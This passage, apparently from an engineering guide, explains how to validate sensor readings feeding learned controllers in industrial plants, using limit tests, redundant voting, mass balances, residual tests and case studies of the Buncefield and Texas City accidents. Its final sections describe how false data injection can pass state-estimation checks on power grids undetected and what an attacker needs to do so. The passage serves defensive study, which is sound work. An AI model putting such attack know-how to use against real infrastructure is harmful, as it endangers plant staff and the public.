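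Limits learned from past data can be much tighter. Wolsing, Thiemt and colleagues (2022), in *Can Industrial Intrusion Detection Be SIMPLE?*, record the lowest and highest value of each signal during normal operation and then widen the range:

$$\text{lower limit} = \min - \frac{\max - \min}{2}, \qquad \text{upper limit} = \max + \frac{\max - \min}{2}$$

They do the same for each signal's rate of change. Suppose that in a month of steady running, the tank's level never rises or falls by more than 60 mm in a minute. The learned limit is then 120 mm a minute in either direction. It would catch a reading that climbs 3 mm a second (180 mm a minute), which the physical limit allows. But when operators fill the tank at start-up, the true level can rise 300 mm in a minute, which causes a false alarm. A shutdown or a change of product can also cause one.

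Separate limits for each operating mode reduce this problem. IOOS similarly varies its limits by season, but it treats a reading outside the seasonal range only as suspect, because extreme water levels can occur at any time of year. A plant that uses mode-specific limits also has to protect the signal that selects the mode, since a false "start-up" status would loosen every limit at once.

Using both physical and learned limits makes sense where physical limits are available. A reading that breaks a correctly calculated physical limit must be wrong, so the controller can reject it at once. A reading that breaks only a learned limit is unusual and worth a second check. A new pump or a leak can also make the physical calculation wrong, so the engineer should review the limits after any change to the equipment.

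### Filtering and compression before the test

Many transmitters and PLCs smooth their readings. If a filter with a 30-second time constant sits between the tank's sensor and the rate test, a false jump of 50 mm becomes a gradual rise whose largest step is 1.6 mm. That is far below the limit, but the full error still reaches the controller within a few minutes. The filter also reduces the noise from 2 mm to about 0.26 mm, so a healthy sensor can fail both the noise test and the frozen-value test.

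Historians cause similar trouble because they skip small changes. If the interface described in AVEVA's *Exception reporting* ignored changes of less than 10 mm, a still tank's level would appear constant. The gaps can be long, since AVEVA recommends one work shift, such as eight hours, as the maximum time between stored values.

Interpolation between stored values can also turn a jump into a slope, as GE's *Spike Logic* explains. If the tank's reading jumps by 100 mm when the last stored value is a minute old, the historian may show a steady rise of 1.7 mm a second, which passes the rate test. To prevent this, GE's software can insert an extra sample before a spike, and AVEVA's interface sends the value from just before the change along with the new one. Engineers need to check that these features are active.

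Compressed records are also a poor basis for learning limits. Thornhill, Choudhury and Shah (2004), in *The impact of compression on data-driven process analyses*, compressed three flow records from BP plants to a tenth of their size and reconstructed them. The reconstructed signals varied less than the originals, and their averages shifted slightly. The researchers warn that alarm limits based on such data may be wrong. In records from another company, some signals had been compressed more than 90-fold, and the original data no longer existed.

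This loss of detail is partly intentional. Bregenzer (2023) writes in *Exception Compression and their Impacts On PI System Performance* that compression is meant to filter out noise while keeping significant process changes. Because the noise test measures what compression removes, the tests should run on unfiltered values in the PLC or its input card. Engineers should also record some uncompressed data, including a start-up, before they set the limits.

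### Results on recorded attacks

Wolsing (2026), in *On the Generalizability and Transferability of Industrial Intrusion Detection Research*, tested learned limits on four public datasets with labelled attacks. SWaT comes from the Secure Water Treatment testbed, WADI and BATADAL cover water distribution, and HAI covers power generation and storage. The table gives the share of attacks that each test detected, with the number of false alarms in brackets:

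| Test | SWaT | WADI | HAI | BATADAL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Range | 67% (7) | 57% (3) | 86% (3) | 43% (0) |
| Rate of change | 72% (27) | 50% (6) | 80% (1) | 50% (3) |
| Time without change | 39% (4) | 50% (1) | 28% (0) | 64% (1) |
| All tests combined | 75% (18) | 64% (8) | 88% (4) | 71% (4) |

The combined row includes a fourth test, which counts how often each value of a signal occurs. That test and the test for time without change apply only to signals with ten or fewer distinct values, such as valve positions, so these results don't measure how well a frozen-value test works on a noisy level sensor.

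On SWaT, the combination caught 27 of 36 attacks, while twelve more complex detectors caught 25 on average. But an attack counts as detected if any alarm overlaps it, even if the alarm comes after the damage. The plant's reaction to the attack probably triggered some of the alarms, because the range test identified the attacked signal in only 18 of the 24 attacks it detected. The rate test's alarms covered 0.3 percent of the attack time, since a false value usually causes a jump only when it starts and ends. A controller that resumed using the signal as soon as the alarm cleared would get almost no protection from this test.

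The false-alarm counts for SWaT are also lower than operators of a working plant should expect. Wolsing left about 22 hours of start-up out of the training data and excluded seven of the 51 signals because they no longer followed their earlier patterns. Both are common practice in this research, but a working plant has to start up, and its signals change over the years.

A range test's performance depends heavily on the margin around the learned range. On SWaT, performance fell sharply when Wolsing reduced the margin below about 60 percent of its usual width. Sarfraz, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, used no margin. They measured the F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of attack time they cover, and equals 1 for a perfect detector. Their range test scored 0.23 on SWaT, about the same as random guessing at 0.22, while Wolsing's scored 0.78.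 The signals that Wolsing excluded may explain part of the gap.

Wolsing asks whether the attacks in these datasets are too easy to detect. In the 2022 study, the combined tests caught only 22 percent of attacks on another water testbed, partly because some attacks, such as network scans, didn't target the process. An attacker who keeps each signal within its limits can evade these tests entirely, so the detection rates in the table are weak evidence of how well the tests would detect a careful attacker.

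### Inputs to a learned controller

Engineers usually rescale a neural network's inputs, often so that the lowest value in the training data becomes 0 and the highest becomes 1. Some software also clips values outside that range to the nearest limit. Suppose the tank's controller was trained on levels between 1.8 and 2.2 metres. A broken wire gives a level of −0.75 metres, which the software clips to 1.8. The controller then opens the inflow, and a range test placed after the clipping does not detect the fault. The tests must therefore run on the raw inputs. CISA and ASD's ACSC, the US and Australian cyber agencies, advise plants to log the inputs and outputs of AI components. The log should include each value before and after clipping.

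A learned controller also needs a check on whether its current inputs resemble its training data. Checking each input against its own training range is a start, but it misses unfamiliar combinations of ordinary values. One way to find them is to measure the distance from the current inputs $x$ to the nearest training example:

$$d(x) = \min_i \sqrt{\sum_j \left(\frac{x_j - x_{i,j}}{s_j}\right)^2}$$

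Here $x_{i,j}$ is the value of input $j$ in training example $i$, and $s_j$ is that input's full range, so that inputs measured in millimetres and in cubic metres per second count equally.

Suppose the controller's readings show the inflow fully open, the outflow shut, and the level down 20 mm over the last ten seconds. Each value is normal by itself, but the closest combination that the tank can produce is about 0.7 away. Sensor noise typically adds only about 0.04, so a threshold between the two is easy to set.

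Detecting a bad value by distance becomes harder with many inputs, because small differences add up and can hide it. Sarfraz and colleagues used nearest-neighbour distance to detect attacks, and it scored 0.78 on SWaT's 51 signals but only 0.28 on WADI's 127. It scored 0.57 on a version of WADI with 112 signals, although the labelled attack periods also differed. These scores are optimistic, because the researchers chose each threshold using the test data. They also consider SWaT too flawed to remain a benchmark. For a controller with many inputs, calculating separate distances for small groups of related signals may work better.

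The comparison should use the controller's training data. If the controller learned in a simulator, the plant's historian may contain conditions it never encountered. If the simulator left out sensor noise, even healthy readings will be some distance from every training example, and the threshold has to allow for that.

A large distance can come from a false reading, but also from a new product or an unusually hot day. The controller's behaviour is untested in all of these cases, which is reason enough to consider switching to the fallback controller. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend setting thresholds for returning to non-AI control, and one could be set on this distance.

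A small distance from the training data is weaker evidence. In the example of the slowly slipping sensor, the level reading stays at 2.0 metres, well inside the training data. The only sign of trouble may be that the flow meters show more liquid entering the tank than leaving it. If the controller receives only the current flows and level, its training data may include many examples of that combination from ordinary filling.

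## Redundant sensors and voting

A second level transmitter would expose the slowly drifting sensor directly, because the gap between the two readings would grow by 1 mm a second. The gap alone would not show which sensor is right. Adding a third sensor usually does, unless the same fault or intruder has affected two of the three.

### Choosing one value from several

When two transmitters disagree, the controller still needs a single level to act on. In the example tank, the higher reading is the safer choice because the main danger is overflow. But one false high reading then makes the controller close the inflow, and downstream demand can drain the tank.

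With three transmitters, the controller can use the median, the middle reading. If they read 2.00, 2.01 and 1.50 metres, the median is 2.00, while the average is 1.84. One false reading cannot push the median outside the range of the two correct ones. If it is lower than both, the median is the lower correct reading, and if it is higher than both, the median is the higher one. The median fails when two sensors are wrong in the same direction.

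The plant runs normally on the median after one sensor fails, so staff may not notice the failure until a second sensor fails. A divergence alarm prevents this by alerting staff when any reading differs from the median by more than a permitted amount.

Shutdown systems often vote on a yes-or-no question, such as whether the level is too high. Kenexis' *Comparison of 2oo3 voting and 2oo2 voting* (2018) explains the usual notation: in two-out-of-three (2oo3) voting, two of the three devices must vote for a shutdown. Suppose each device has a 0.01 chance of missing a dangerous level and a 0.01 chance of voting for a shutdown needlessly. If the devices fail independently, the arrangements compare as follows:

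| Arrangement | Misses a dangerous level | Shuts down needlessly |
|---|---|---|
| One device | 0.01 | 0.01 |
| One out of two | 0.0001 | 0.02 |
| Two out of two | 0.02 | 0.0001 |
| Two out of three | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |

Two-out-of-three voting is popular because it protects against both false shutdowns and missed ones. While one device is out for repair, the plant has to use either one-out-of-two or two-out-of-two voting, and engineers should decide in advance which.

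### Setting the permitted difference

Two healthy transmitters never agree exactly. Their calibration errors differ, and so do their response times. A transmitter that smooths its output with time constant $\tau$ lags behind a steadily rising level by $v\tau$, where $v$ is the rate of rise. The permitted difference should cover all of this plus noise:

$$D = c_1 + c_2 + v\,|\tau_1 - \tau_2| + 3\sqrt{2}\,\sigma$$

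Suppose technicians calibrate each of the tank's transmitters to within 10 mm, so calibration error can make two readings differ by up to 20 mm. If their time constants are 2 and 6 seconds, the lags differ by another 20 mm at the fastest rise of 5 mm a second. Noise adds 8.5 mm, so $D$ is 48.5 mm, or about 50 mm. Giving both transmitters the same time constant would reduce $D$ to about 30 mm.

With a limit of 50 mm, the alarm would detect the slipping sensor within about 80 seconds, even if the calibration errors hid the first 20 mm. The tank would take ten minutes to overflow. A drift of 1 mm an hour, which the earlier prediction check could never detect, would trigger the alarm within about three days.

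Errors smaller than the limit go undetected, so the engineer should check that the plant can tolerate them. Ottermo, Hauge and Håbrekke (2021), in *Reliability Data for Safety Equipment*, give a deviation of more than 5 percent from the true level as an example of a dangerous failure in a level transmitter. At the tank's target level, 5 percent is 100 mm, so a 50 mm limit leaves a margin of 50 mm.

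### When sensors fail together

A failure probability of 0.01 is realistic. Ottermo and colleagues estimate, mainly from data on Norwegian oil and gas facilities, that a level transmitter develops 1.9 dangerous, undetected failures per million hours. If staff test the transmitter once a year, such a failure lasts six months on average, so the transmitter has an undetected failure about 0.8 percent of the time.

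Two-out-of-three voting fails when at least two sensors fail. If each fails independently with probability $p = 0.01$, the chance is

$$3p^2(1-p) + p^3 \approx 0.0003$$

That is about 33 times better than one sensor. But a single event, such as a power failure or a repeated calibration mistake, can disable several sensors at once. Engineers call this a common-cause failure. In the simplest model, a fraction $\beta$ of each sensor's failures affects all three:

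$$P \approx \beta p + 3\big((1-\beta)p\big)^2$$

| Share of failures common to all three | From the common cause | From separate failures | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0.0003 | 0.0003 |
| 5 percent | 0.0005 | 0.0003 | 0.0008 |
| 15 percent | 0.0015 | 0.0002 | 0.0017 |

At 5 percent, the common cause accounts for about two-thirds of the total. Adding more sensors of the same kind could not bring the total below 0.0005.

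The 15 percent figure comes from *Common Cause Failures in Safety Instrumented Systems* (Hauge, Hoem and colleagues, 2015), which reviewed about 12,000 maintenance records from six oil and gas installations. It suggested a $\beta$ of 15 percent for process transmitters, where an earlier handbook had used 6 percent. In one case, nine level transmitters gave wrong readings because their measuring principle did not suit the application. In another, someone had set up three pressure transmitters with their ranges reversed. The number of such failures varied greatly between installations, so a plant should check its own maintenance records before relying on a general figure.

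Ottermo and colleagues give a $\beta$ of 10 percent for a pair of level transmitters. With three sensors, any of three pairs can fail together and defeat the vote, so their handbook doubles $\beta$ for two-out-of-three voting. Tripling it would count failures of all three sensors more than once. Shared causes then contribute $0.10 \times 2 \times 0.01 = 0.002$, so three transmitters are at most five times as reliable as one.

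These calculations don't apply to an attacker who controls a shared gateway and can make all three readings wrong together, in perfect agreement.

### Choosing sensors that fail for different reasons

Engineers reduce common-cause failures by making redundant sensors differ from one another. Each kind of difference removes some shared causes and leaves others:

| What differs | What it helps to remove | What can still affect both sensors |
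|---|---|---|
| Measuring principle | Errors from density, foam or blocked ports | Lost power, a shared network, wrong scaling |
| Supplier | Design and manufacturing defects, bad firmware | Process conditions that upset the shared principle |
| Power and cabling | A failed supply, a cut cable, a flooded junction box | Calibration mistakes |
| Network path | A failed switch, an intruder in one gateway | An intruder where the paths meet |
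| Calibration crew | One person's repeated mistake | Wrong instructions that both crews follow |

The most important difference between redundant sensors is often their measuring principle. A pressure transmitter at the bottom of a tank calculates the level from the weight of the liquid above it. If the liquid is 5 percent less dense than the engineer assumed, a true level of 2.0 metres reads as 1.9. Three such transmitters would all read 1.9, and so would their median. A radar gauge above the surface doesn't depend on density, so its reading would differ from theirs, although foam might distort it. A US Nuclear Regulatory Commission study of how much diversity a safety system needs also ranked difference of technology first.

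Changing only a redundant sensor's supplier does less than changing its technology. According to the refining magazine PTQ (2024), sensors from different makers that use the same technology still respond alike to outside disturbances. PTQ also recommends separate tappings (the openings through which instruments connect to the vessel), junction boxes and cables. Primatech's *The importance of diversity for redundant safeguards* lists shared tappings among the common causes of failure, since one plug of sediment can block every instrument connected there.

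Plants can calibrate redundant transmitters on different dates as well as with different crews. The 61508 Association's *Fault Tolerant Systems* (2023) includes staggered testing in its reliability calculations. If staff test each of three transmitters once a year, four months apart, they can find a fault common to all three within four months instead of a year. When they find a fault in one transmitter, they need to check the other two.

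Using different types of sensors complicates the divergence alarm. A pressure transmitter and a radar gauge give different level readings whenever the liquid's density changes, so the alarm has to allow a larger difference or the PLC has to correct for density. The separate network paths also have to meet somewhere, usually in the computer that calculates the median. An intruder with control of that computer can replace the result regardless of the sensor readings.

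### The Buncefield explosion

The Buncefield fuel depot had two very different devices to prevent an overflow, and both failed on the same night, according to the official investigation, the COMAH Competent Authority's *Buncefield*. On the evening of 10 December 2005, petrol began flowing into Tank 912, which could hold 6 million litres. At 03:05 the next morning, the level gauge froze while the tank continued to fill. The gauge's three high-level alarms all used its reading, so none could sound.

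A separate switch near the top of the tank should have stopped the flow. It had a test lever that needed a padlock to hold it in the working position. The installers apparently thought the padlock was only there to prevent tampering, and they left it off, which disabled the switch. Petrol began to overflow by 05:37, two and a half hours after the gauge froze, and the vapour exploded shortly after 06:01. More than 40 people were injured, and the fire burned for five days.

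Buncefield had no learned controller, but one that relied on the gauge would have received the same frozen level. The supervisors could not see the flow rate in the pipeline filling the tank, so they could not easily check the gauge against it.

The two devices used different mechanisms, but the same contractor supplied and installed the switch and maintained the gauge. Neither the contractor nor the depot's managers dealt with the warning signs. The gauge had stuck 14 times since the end of August, about once a week, and nobody had established why. Because the gauge was unreliable and the switch was often inoperable, an assessor who gave each device a failure probability of 0.01, and so calculated a 1 in 10,000 chance of both failing, would have underestimated the risk.

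A working alarm that compared the tank's measured level with its expected filling could have warned the supervisors. The COMAH Competent Authority says later versions of the gauging system could raise such an alarm. According to the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, the installed system already let operators enter a tank's intended movement and could raise an alarm if the level didn't match it, but it seems nobody had set this up correctly for Tank 912 that night.

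### How many false sensors a plant can tolerate

Research on secure state estimation gives a general limit on how many falsified sensors a defender can tolerate. Suppose an attacker can falsify any $M$ of a plant's $N$ sensors, and the defender doesn't know which. The defender can be sure of calculating the plant's true state only if the state could still be determined from the sensors left after removing any $2M$.

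If up to $M$ sensors may be false, $2M$ sensors measuring the same quantity are not enough to identify its true value, because the readings can split evenly between two values and either half could be false. For example, if one of two level sensors may be false and they read 2.0 and 2.4 metres, either reading could be the true level. A third sensor is needed to show which is correct. If two sensors may be false, four could read 2.0, 2.0, 2.4 and 2.4, so a fifth is needed.

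Shoukry and Tabuada (2013), in *Event-Triggered State Observers for Sparse Sensor Noise/Attacks*, prove the general case in much the same way. Suppose two different states, $x$ and $x'$, both fit the recorded readings $Y$:

$$Y = Ox + E = Ox' + E' \quad\Rightarrow\quad O(x - x') = E' - E$$

Here $O$ gives the readings that each state should produce, and $E$ and $E'$ are the false parts of the readings under each explanation. At most $M$ sensors are false under each explanation, so $E' - E$ is nonzero for at most $2M$ sensors. The remaining sensors would read the same in both states. If those sensors are always enough to tell any two states apart, the second explanation is impossible.

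The number of false sensors a system can tolerate depends on what its sensors measure as well as how many it has. Consider two unconnected tanks with three level sensors each. With one false sensor, both levels are recoverable, because removing any two sensors leaves at least one on each tank. With two false sensors, the defender must be able to recover both levels after losing any four, which could include all three on one tank. Six sensors therefore can't guarantee both levels against two false readings, although five on a single tank could guarantee that tank's level.

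The proof assumes a linear plant, an accurate model and no measurement noise. With noise, the defender can only estimate the state to within some error. The limit also depends on a realistic $M$. For example, if three sensors share one gateway, $M$ should be at least 3. *Attack Detection using Time Series Foundation Models* (Anand, Nguyen and Pappas, 2026) considers an attacker who can falsify every reading on the network, and tests forecasts as substitutes for the missing redundancy.

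A plant that doesn't meet the $2M$ condition can still be controlled cautiously. In *Computationally Efficient Safe Control of Linear Systems under Severe Sensor Attacks*, Tan, Ong and colleagues (2025) show that if the state is recoverable after removing any $M$ sensors, the readings leave only a finite number of possible states. They warn that the attacker's value may then get the most votes, so their controller chooses an action that is safe for every possible state. With two level sensors reading 2.0 and 2.4 metres, it would have to guard against overflow as if the level were 2.4 metres.

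A defender may not need to know the system's whole state. In *Runtime Assurance Under Measurement Attack*, Al-Eryani (2026) studied a learned controller for a mobile phone network, with a monitor that hands over to a fallback controller near a safety limit. Because the monitor needs only the quantities that determine safety, it could tolerate two or three false measurements on the modelled network, depending on the safety limit, instead of one. Protecting a few measurements helped even more. When the attacker could not influence three of them, all six of the others could be false. A plant may similarly gain more from one well-protected level sensor than from several extra ones on an exposed network.

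### Duplicate inputs to a learned controller

A learned controller that receives all three level readings will not necessarily vote among them. If the readings almost always agree in training, the controller earns nearly the same reward whether it averages them or uses only one. If one sensor is more accurate, training tends to give it more weight. Suppose a radar gauge has 1 mm of noise and two pressure transmitters have 2 mm each. The weighted average with the least noise gives the radar two-thirds of the weight, so a radar reading that is 300 mm too low would lower the estimate by 200 mm, while the median of the three readings would hardly change.

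Experiments on other learned systems support the same conclusion. *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models* (2019) showed that ordinary training on several overlapping inputs does not guarantee good results when one of them is corrupted. In *Targeted Modality Dropout for Real-Robot Manipulation Robust to Intermittent Vision Loss*, Shikada, Osamura and colleagues (2026) tested a two-armed robot that relied too heavily on its cameras. When they interrupted its vision at random, its successes fell from 14 of 30 attempts to 2.

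Hiding inputs during training can reduce this dependence. Shikada and colleagues trained the robot while hiding whichever kind of input it relied on most, and it succeeded in 15 out of 30 attempts despite the interruptions. Hiding inputs at random worked badly on many tasks, even with vision intact, but it worked well in *Two kinds of robustness are not the same* (2026), a study of an event detector with eight sensors. On a scale where 1 is perfect and 0.5 is guessing, the ordinary detector scored 0.741 with four sensors missing, while the detector trained with missing sensors scored 0.982. With seven missing, neither did much better than guessing.

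To tolerate sensor loss, a controller has to be trained on losses as severe as those the plant might suffer. *Dynamic Plasma Shape Control with Arbitrary Sensor Subsets* (2026) trained controllers while randomly removing some of their 114 sensors. A controller trained with only 10 percent removed could not cope when most were missing, whichever sensors remained.

Most of these experiments removed readings instead of replacing them with believable false ones. A controller that has learned to cope with a missing level reading may still follow a false one. It is therefore safer to calculate the median in the PLC and give the controller only that value, keeping the individual readings for the divergence alarm. If the controller needs every reading, its training should include errors in each one, and the engineer should then test it by falsifying each reading in turn.

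## Comparing different sensors through a plant model

Many tanks have only one level transmitter, but most have flow meters on the pipes leading in and out. The flow readings show how fast the level should be changing, so an engineer can use them to check the transmitter. Sediment in the transmitter's port or a wrong density setting doesn't affect a flow meter, so this check is more independent than a comparison with a second transmitter of the same kind.

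### The tank's mass balance

The slipping level sensor in the earlier example reads a steady 2.0 metres while the true level rises by 1 mm a second. If the inflow meter reads 0.03 cubic metres per second and the outflow meter reads 0.02, the difference, spread over 10 square metres, should raise the level by 1 mm a second, or 60 mm a minute, but the level reading doesn't change.

Ordinary sensor error explains very little of this gap. If the flow meters are each off by 1 percent in opposite directions, their errors add up to 3 mm of level a minute. Noise in the two level readings contributes 2.8 mm, so the combined error is $\sqrt{3^2 + 2.8^2} \approx 4$ mm. The gap is 15 times as large. With a threshold of 17 mm (3 mm for the meters plus five standard deviations of noise), a check over the last minute would raise an alarm about 17 seconds after the slip began, more than nine minutes before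 the tank would overflow.

The check is much weaker against slow errors. The noise stays at 2.8 mm over any period, but a steady flow-meter error of 0.05 mm a second adds up to 180 mm in an hour. The check therefore can't distinguish a level sensor that drifts by 150 mm an hour from a pair of slightly inaccurate flow meters, and the tank overflows after four hours. A second level transmitter with a 50 mm divergence alarm would catch this drift within half an hour, so a plant benefits from both checks.

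If software corrects the flow meters against the level reading until the balance closes, the corrections will also hide a slow drift in the level sensor. A manual measurement of the tank's depth is a safer reference.

A failed balance doesn't show which of the three instruments is wrong, and a leak or an unmetered pipe can also cause it. Other physical relations help narrow down the cause. For example, the inflow valve's position and the pressure across it predict the inflow. If that prediction matches the inflow meter, the level transmitter and the outflow meter are more likely to be wrong than the inflow meter.

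Energy balances connect flow meters with thermometers. In a heat exchanger running steadily, the hot stream loses as much heat as the cold stream gains, apart from small losses:

$$\dot m_h c\,(T_{h,\text{in}} - T_{h,\text{out}}) = \dot m_c c\,(T_{c,\text{out}} - T_{c,\text{in}})$$

Here $\dot m$ is the mass flow of each stream, $c$ the heat capacity of water and $T$ the temperature. If hot water flowing at 2 kg/s cools from 80 to 60 °C, it gives up 167 kW, which should warm cold water flowing at 4 kg/s from 20 to 30 °C. If the thermometer at the cold-water outlet reads 26 °C, 67 kW is unaccounted for, far more than an insulated exchanger should lose. During start-up, the metal also absorbs heat, so the check needs a wider limit or a model that includes the metal.

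### The Texas City explosion

On 23 March 2005, operators at BP's Texas City refinery overfilled a distillation tower during start-up. The explosion that followed killed 15 people and injured 180. According to the U.S. Chemical Safety Board's investigation report, *Refinery Explosion and Fire* (2007), the tower was 170 feet (52 metres) tall, but its level transmitter covered only about 5 feet near the bottom.

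Just after 10 a.m., the instruments showed 20,000 barrels a day flowing into the tower and 4,100 flowing out. The outlet valve was shut, and investigators concluded that probably nothing was leaving. Over the next three hours, the level reading fell from 97 to 79 percent of the transmitter's range while the tower filled. At 1:04 p.m., ten minutes before the tower overflowed, the display showed 7.9 feet of liquid, but the tower held 158 feet.

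The level reading was in range and changed slowly, so it would probably have passed range, rate-of-change and frozen-value tests. Technicians had calibrated the transmitter for a liquid of the wrong density. The transmitter was also a displacer type, which measures the buoyant force on a submerged body. Once liquid covers that body, a further rise in level adds no force, and heating the liquid makes it less dense, so the reading falls. A separate high-level alarm failed, and the glass for checking the level by eye was too dirty to use.

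Although one of the flow readings was false, together they still showed a net gain of 15,900 barrels a day, or about 2,000 barrels in three hours, while the level reading fell. But the control system displayed inflow and outflow on separate screens and didn't calculate the balance between them. The operator thought the level was dropping because liquid was moving into other equipment. He didn't know that the night shift had already filled that equipment. A running balance over the whole unit, started when filling began, would have included the liquid already there.

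The last few minutes also show why a mass balance may need temperature readings. Shortly after 1 p.m., more liquid was leaving the tower than entering it, but the level kept rising because the liquid expanded as it heated.

The U.S. Chemical Safety Board compares this with a 1994 explosion at Texaco's Milford Haven refinery in Wales, where operators also had no material balance on their displays. The instruments for level, outflow and outlet valve position were all inaccurate, so a balance around the tower alone might have misled them too. Including meters on neighbouring equipment would have made the balance more reliable.

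The U.S. Chemical Safety Board's *BP America (Texas City) Refinery Explosion* (2007) recommended several level indicators, automatic controls against overfilling, and displays that clearly show each tower's material balance. The refinery had no learned controller, and a better display would not have helped one. A plant with a learned controller needs software that calculates the material balance and stops the controller from using the level reading when the two disagree.

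### A model that predicts every reading

A plant with many sensors needs a model that predicts all their readings together. The model keeps an estimate of the plant's state, which in the tank is just the level. In each cycle, it compares the readings with its predictions and then updates the estimate:

$$r_k = y_k - C\hat{x}_k, \qquad \hat{x}_{k+1} = A\hat{x}_k + Bu_k + Kr_k$$

Here $\hat{x}_k$ is the estimated state, $y_k$ the readings, $r_k$ the residuals and $u_k$ the known inputs. $A$ and $B$ describe how the plant changes, and $C$ gives the readings each state should produce. $K$ sets how strongly the residuals correct the estimate. In the tank, $A$ and $C$ are 1, and $Bu_k$ is the rise in level that the flow meters imply.

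The choice of $K$ affects which errors are visible. With $K = 1$, the estimate jumps to each new reading, so the slipping sensor leaves a residual of only 1 mm, too small to see in 2.8 mm of noise. With $K = 0.1$, the estimate follows the sensor more slowly, and the residual grows to 10 mm against about 2 mm of noise. Making $K$ much smaller also lets flow-meter errors build up in the residual. At $K = 0.001$, a steady flow-meter error of 0.05 mm a second eventually produces a residual of 50 mm even when the level sensor is healthy.

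A plant that trained its controller in a simulator can adapt that simulator to compare sensors. If engineers built the simulator from faulty records, its predictions may match the faulty sensor's readings. If engineers can't write the plant's equations, they can fit a model to its historical data instead.

### Testing for sudden and slow errors

The chi-square test combines all the current residuals into one number:

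$$g_k = r_k^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1} r_k$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ holds the variances and covariances of the residuals during normal operation. If the residuals are independent, $g_k$ is the sum of their squares after each residual is divided by its standard deviation. When the sensors are healthy and the noise is normally distributed, $g_k$ follows the chi-square distribution with one degree of freedom for each reading, so an engineer can look up the threshold for any false-alarm rate.

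With three readings, a threshold of 16.3 gives false alarms 0.1 percent of the time. If all three residuals reach 2.5 standard deviations at once, $g_k$ is 18.75 and the alarm sounds, even though none would have crossed a three-sigma limit. At one sample a second, limiting false alarms to one every 20 days requires a threshold of about 32.

This test suits sudden, large errors because it can raise an alarm after one sample. But it forgets each sample as soon as the next arrives, so a small error that persists may never trigger it. The cumulative-sum test adds up small errors in the same direction. For a level sensor that may be reading low, it calculates

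$$S_k = \max(0,\; S_{k-1} - r_k - \kappa)$$

and raises an alarm when $S_k$ exceeds a threshold. A second sum with the sign of $r_k$ reversed covers a sensor that reads high. The allowance $\kappa$ keeps small model errors from accumulating.

In the tank, the flow meters can contribute at most 0.08 mm a second at full flow, so 0.1 mm is a reasonable allowance. If the test uses the simple one-second residuals, most of the level noise cancels in the sum, because each reading's noise counts once positively and once negatively. With accurate flow meters, a threshold of 15 mm then gives about one false alarm in three weeks. The table compares it with a 14 mm threshold on each one-second residual:

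| Error in the level reading | Time until overflow | Single residual | Cumulative sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drops 50 mm at once | No overflow, level 50 mm too high | 1 second | 1 second |
| Slips 1 mm a second | 10 minutes | Only by chance | About 17 seconds |
| Slips 0.2 mm a second | 50 minutes | Only by chance | About 2.5 minutes |
| Slips 0.04 mm a second | 4 hours | Only by chance | Only by chance |

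The cumulative-sum test does at least as well in every row, but the chi-square test is still useful in a larger plant because it covers dozens of signals with one threshold. The cumulative-sum test needs two sums and a suitable allowance for each signal. If the allowance is too small, slight model errors cause false alarms, and if it is too large, the test misses slow drift.

Both thresholds also depend on how well the engineer knows the noise. *Algorithmic detection of false data injection attacks in cyber-physical systems* (Das, Ghosh and Chatterjee, 2025) gives a threshold formula that needs only an upper bound on the size of the noise and doesn't assume the noise is normally distributed. In the paper's experiments, the test performed about as well as an optimal cumulative-sum test. The false-alarm guarantee covers attackers who act intermittently, and the missed-detection guarantee requires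 the false data to exceed a minimum strength. Neither guarantee gives much assurance against a small error that continues for hours.

### State estimation on a power grid

Grid operators have compared different sensors through a model for decades, because a grid usually has more meters than unknown quantities. Consider three substations, A, B and C, joined in a loop by three identical lines. Meter 1 measures the power from A to B, meter 3 the power from B to C, and meter 2 the power from A to C. In the usual simplified model, each flow is proportional to the difference between the voltage angles at the ends of the line. The difference from A to B plus the difference from B to C is the difference from A to C, so

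$$z_1 + z_3 = z_2$$

Suppose the true flows are 30, 20 and 50 megawatts (MW). If meter 2 wrongly shows 80, the equation is out by 30. State estimation finds the angles that fit all the readings best, so here it adjusts each reading by 10 MW and leaves three residuals of that size. In general, with readings $z$, a matrix $H$ that describes the grid and weights $W$ that favour accurate meters, it calculates

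$$\hat{x} = (H^{\mathsf T} W H)^{-1} H^{\mathsf T} W z, \qquad J = (z - H\hat{x})^{\mathsf T}\, W\, (z - H\hat{x})$$

and compares $J$ with a chi-square threshold. The number of degrees of freedom is the number of readings minus the number of unknown angles. In the loop it is one, because one angle serves as the reference and leaves two unknown. If each meter has noise with a standard deviation of 2 MW, $J$ is 75, while the threshold for 1 percent false alarms is 6.6.

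All three residuals are the same size, so the test shows that a meter is wrong without showing which. On a larger grid, operators can remove the reading whose residual is largest relative to that residual's normal size, then estimate again. This works for independent errors, but related errors can make an accurate meter look like the worst one. The grid model can also be wrong. In 2003, the Midwest estimator failed because its model had the wrong status for a line.

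Now suppose meters 1 and 2 both read 30 MW too high. They show 60 and 80 while meter 3 still shows 20, so the equation holds and the residual is zero. A learned controller that relieves overloaded lines might redirect power away from a line that has plenty of spare capacity.

Liu, Ning and Reiter (2009) proved the general result in *False Data Injection Attacks against State Estimation in Electric Power Grids*. If the false part of the readings has the form $a = Hc$ for any change $c$ in the state, then

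$$(z + Hc) - H(\hat{x} + c) = z - H\hat{x}$$

The estimate moves by $c$, but the residual stays the same however large $c$ is. Lowering the threshold doesn't help, because the false readings are exactly what the meters would show if the grid were in the false state. Recorded readings can also satisfy the equations.

### What an attacker would need

A coordinated change requires access to the right meters. In simulations of a standard 300-bus grid with 1,122 meters, Liu and colleagues found that falsifying the readings of 10 was usually enough to give one chosen voltage angle a false value. This is less than 1 percent of the meters, but many meters are in guarded substations.

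The attacker also needs to know the grid's current configuration. Liu, Ning and Reiter (2011), in the journal version of the paper, point out that planned maintenance and sudden failures change it often, and that normally only the control centre has the current version. The proof also uses a simplified, linear model, but real power flows are nonlinear, so false data that fit the linear model exactly may still leave a residual in a more accurate one. To avoid this, an attacker generally needs a good estimate of the grid's present voltages as well as its layout.

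However, *Partial grid false data injection attacks against state estimation* (Margossian, Sayed and colleagues, 2019) showed on a 14-bus grid that an attacker who knows only one section of the grid can still change readings without detection. Attackers may also be able to infer a grid model from historical data.

These requirements make the attack difficult for an outsider who has to break into meters one at a time. An intruder in the control centre's data server is much more dangerous, because the readings pass through it and the grid model may be stored nearby. Authenticating messages from the substations doesn't help if the intruder changes the values after the server has checked the tags.

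Liu and colleagues mention that experienced control-room staff might also hinder an attack by noticing something odd before they act on the false estimate. A learned controller that acts directly on the estimate removes that obstacle.

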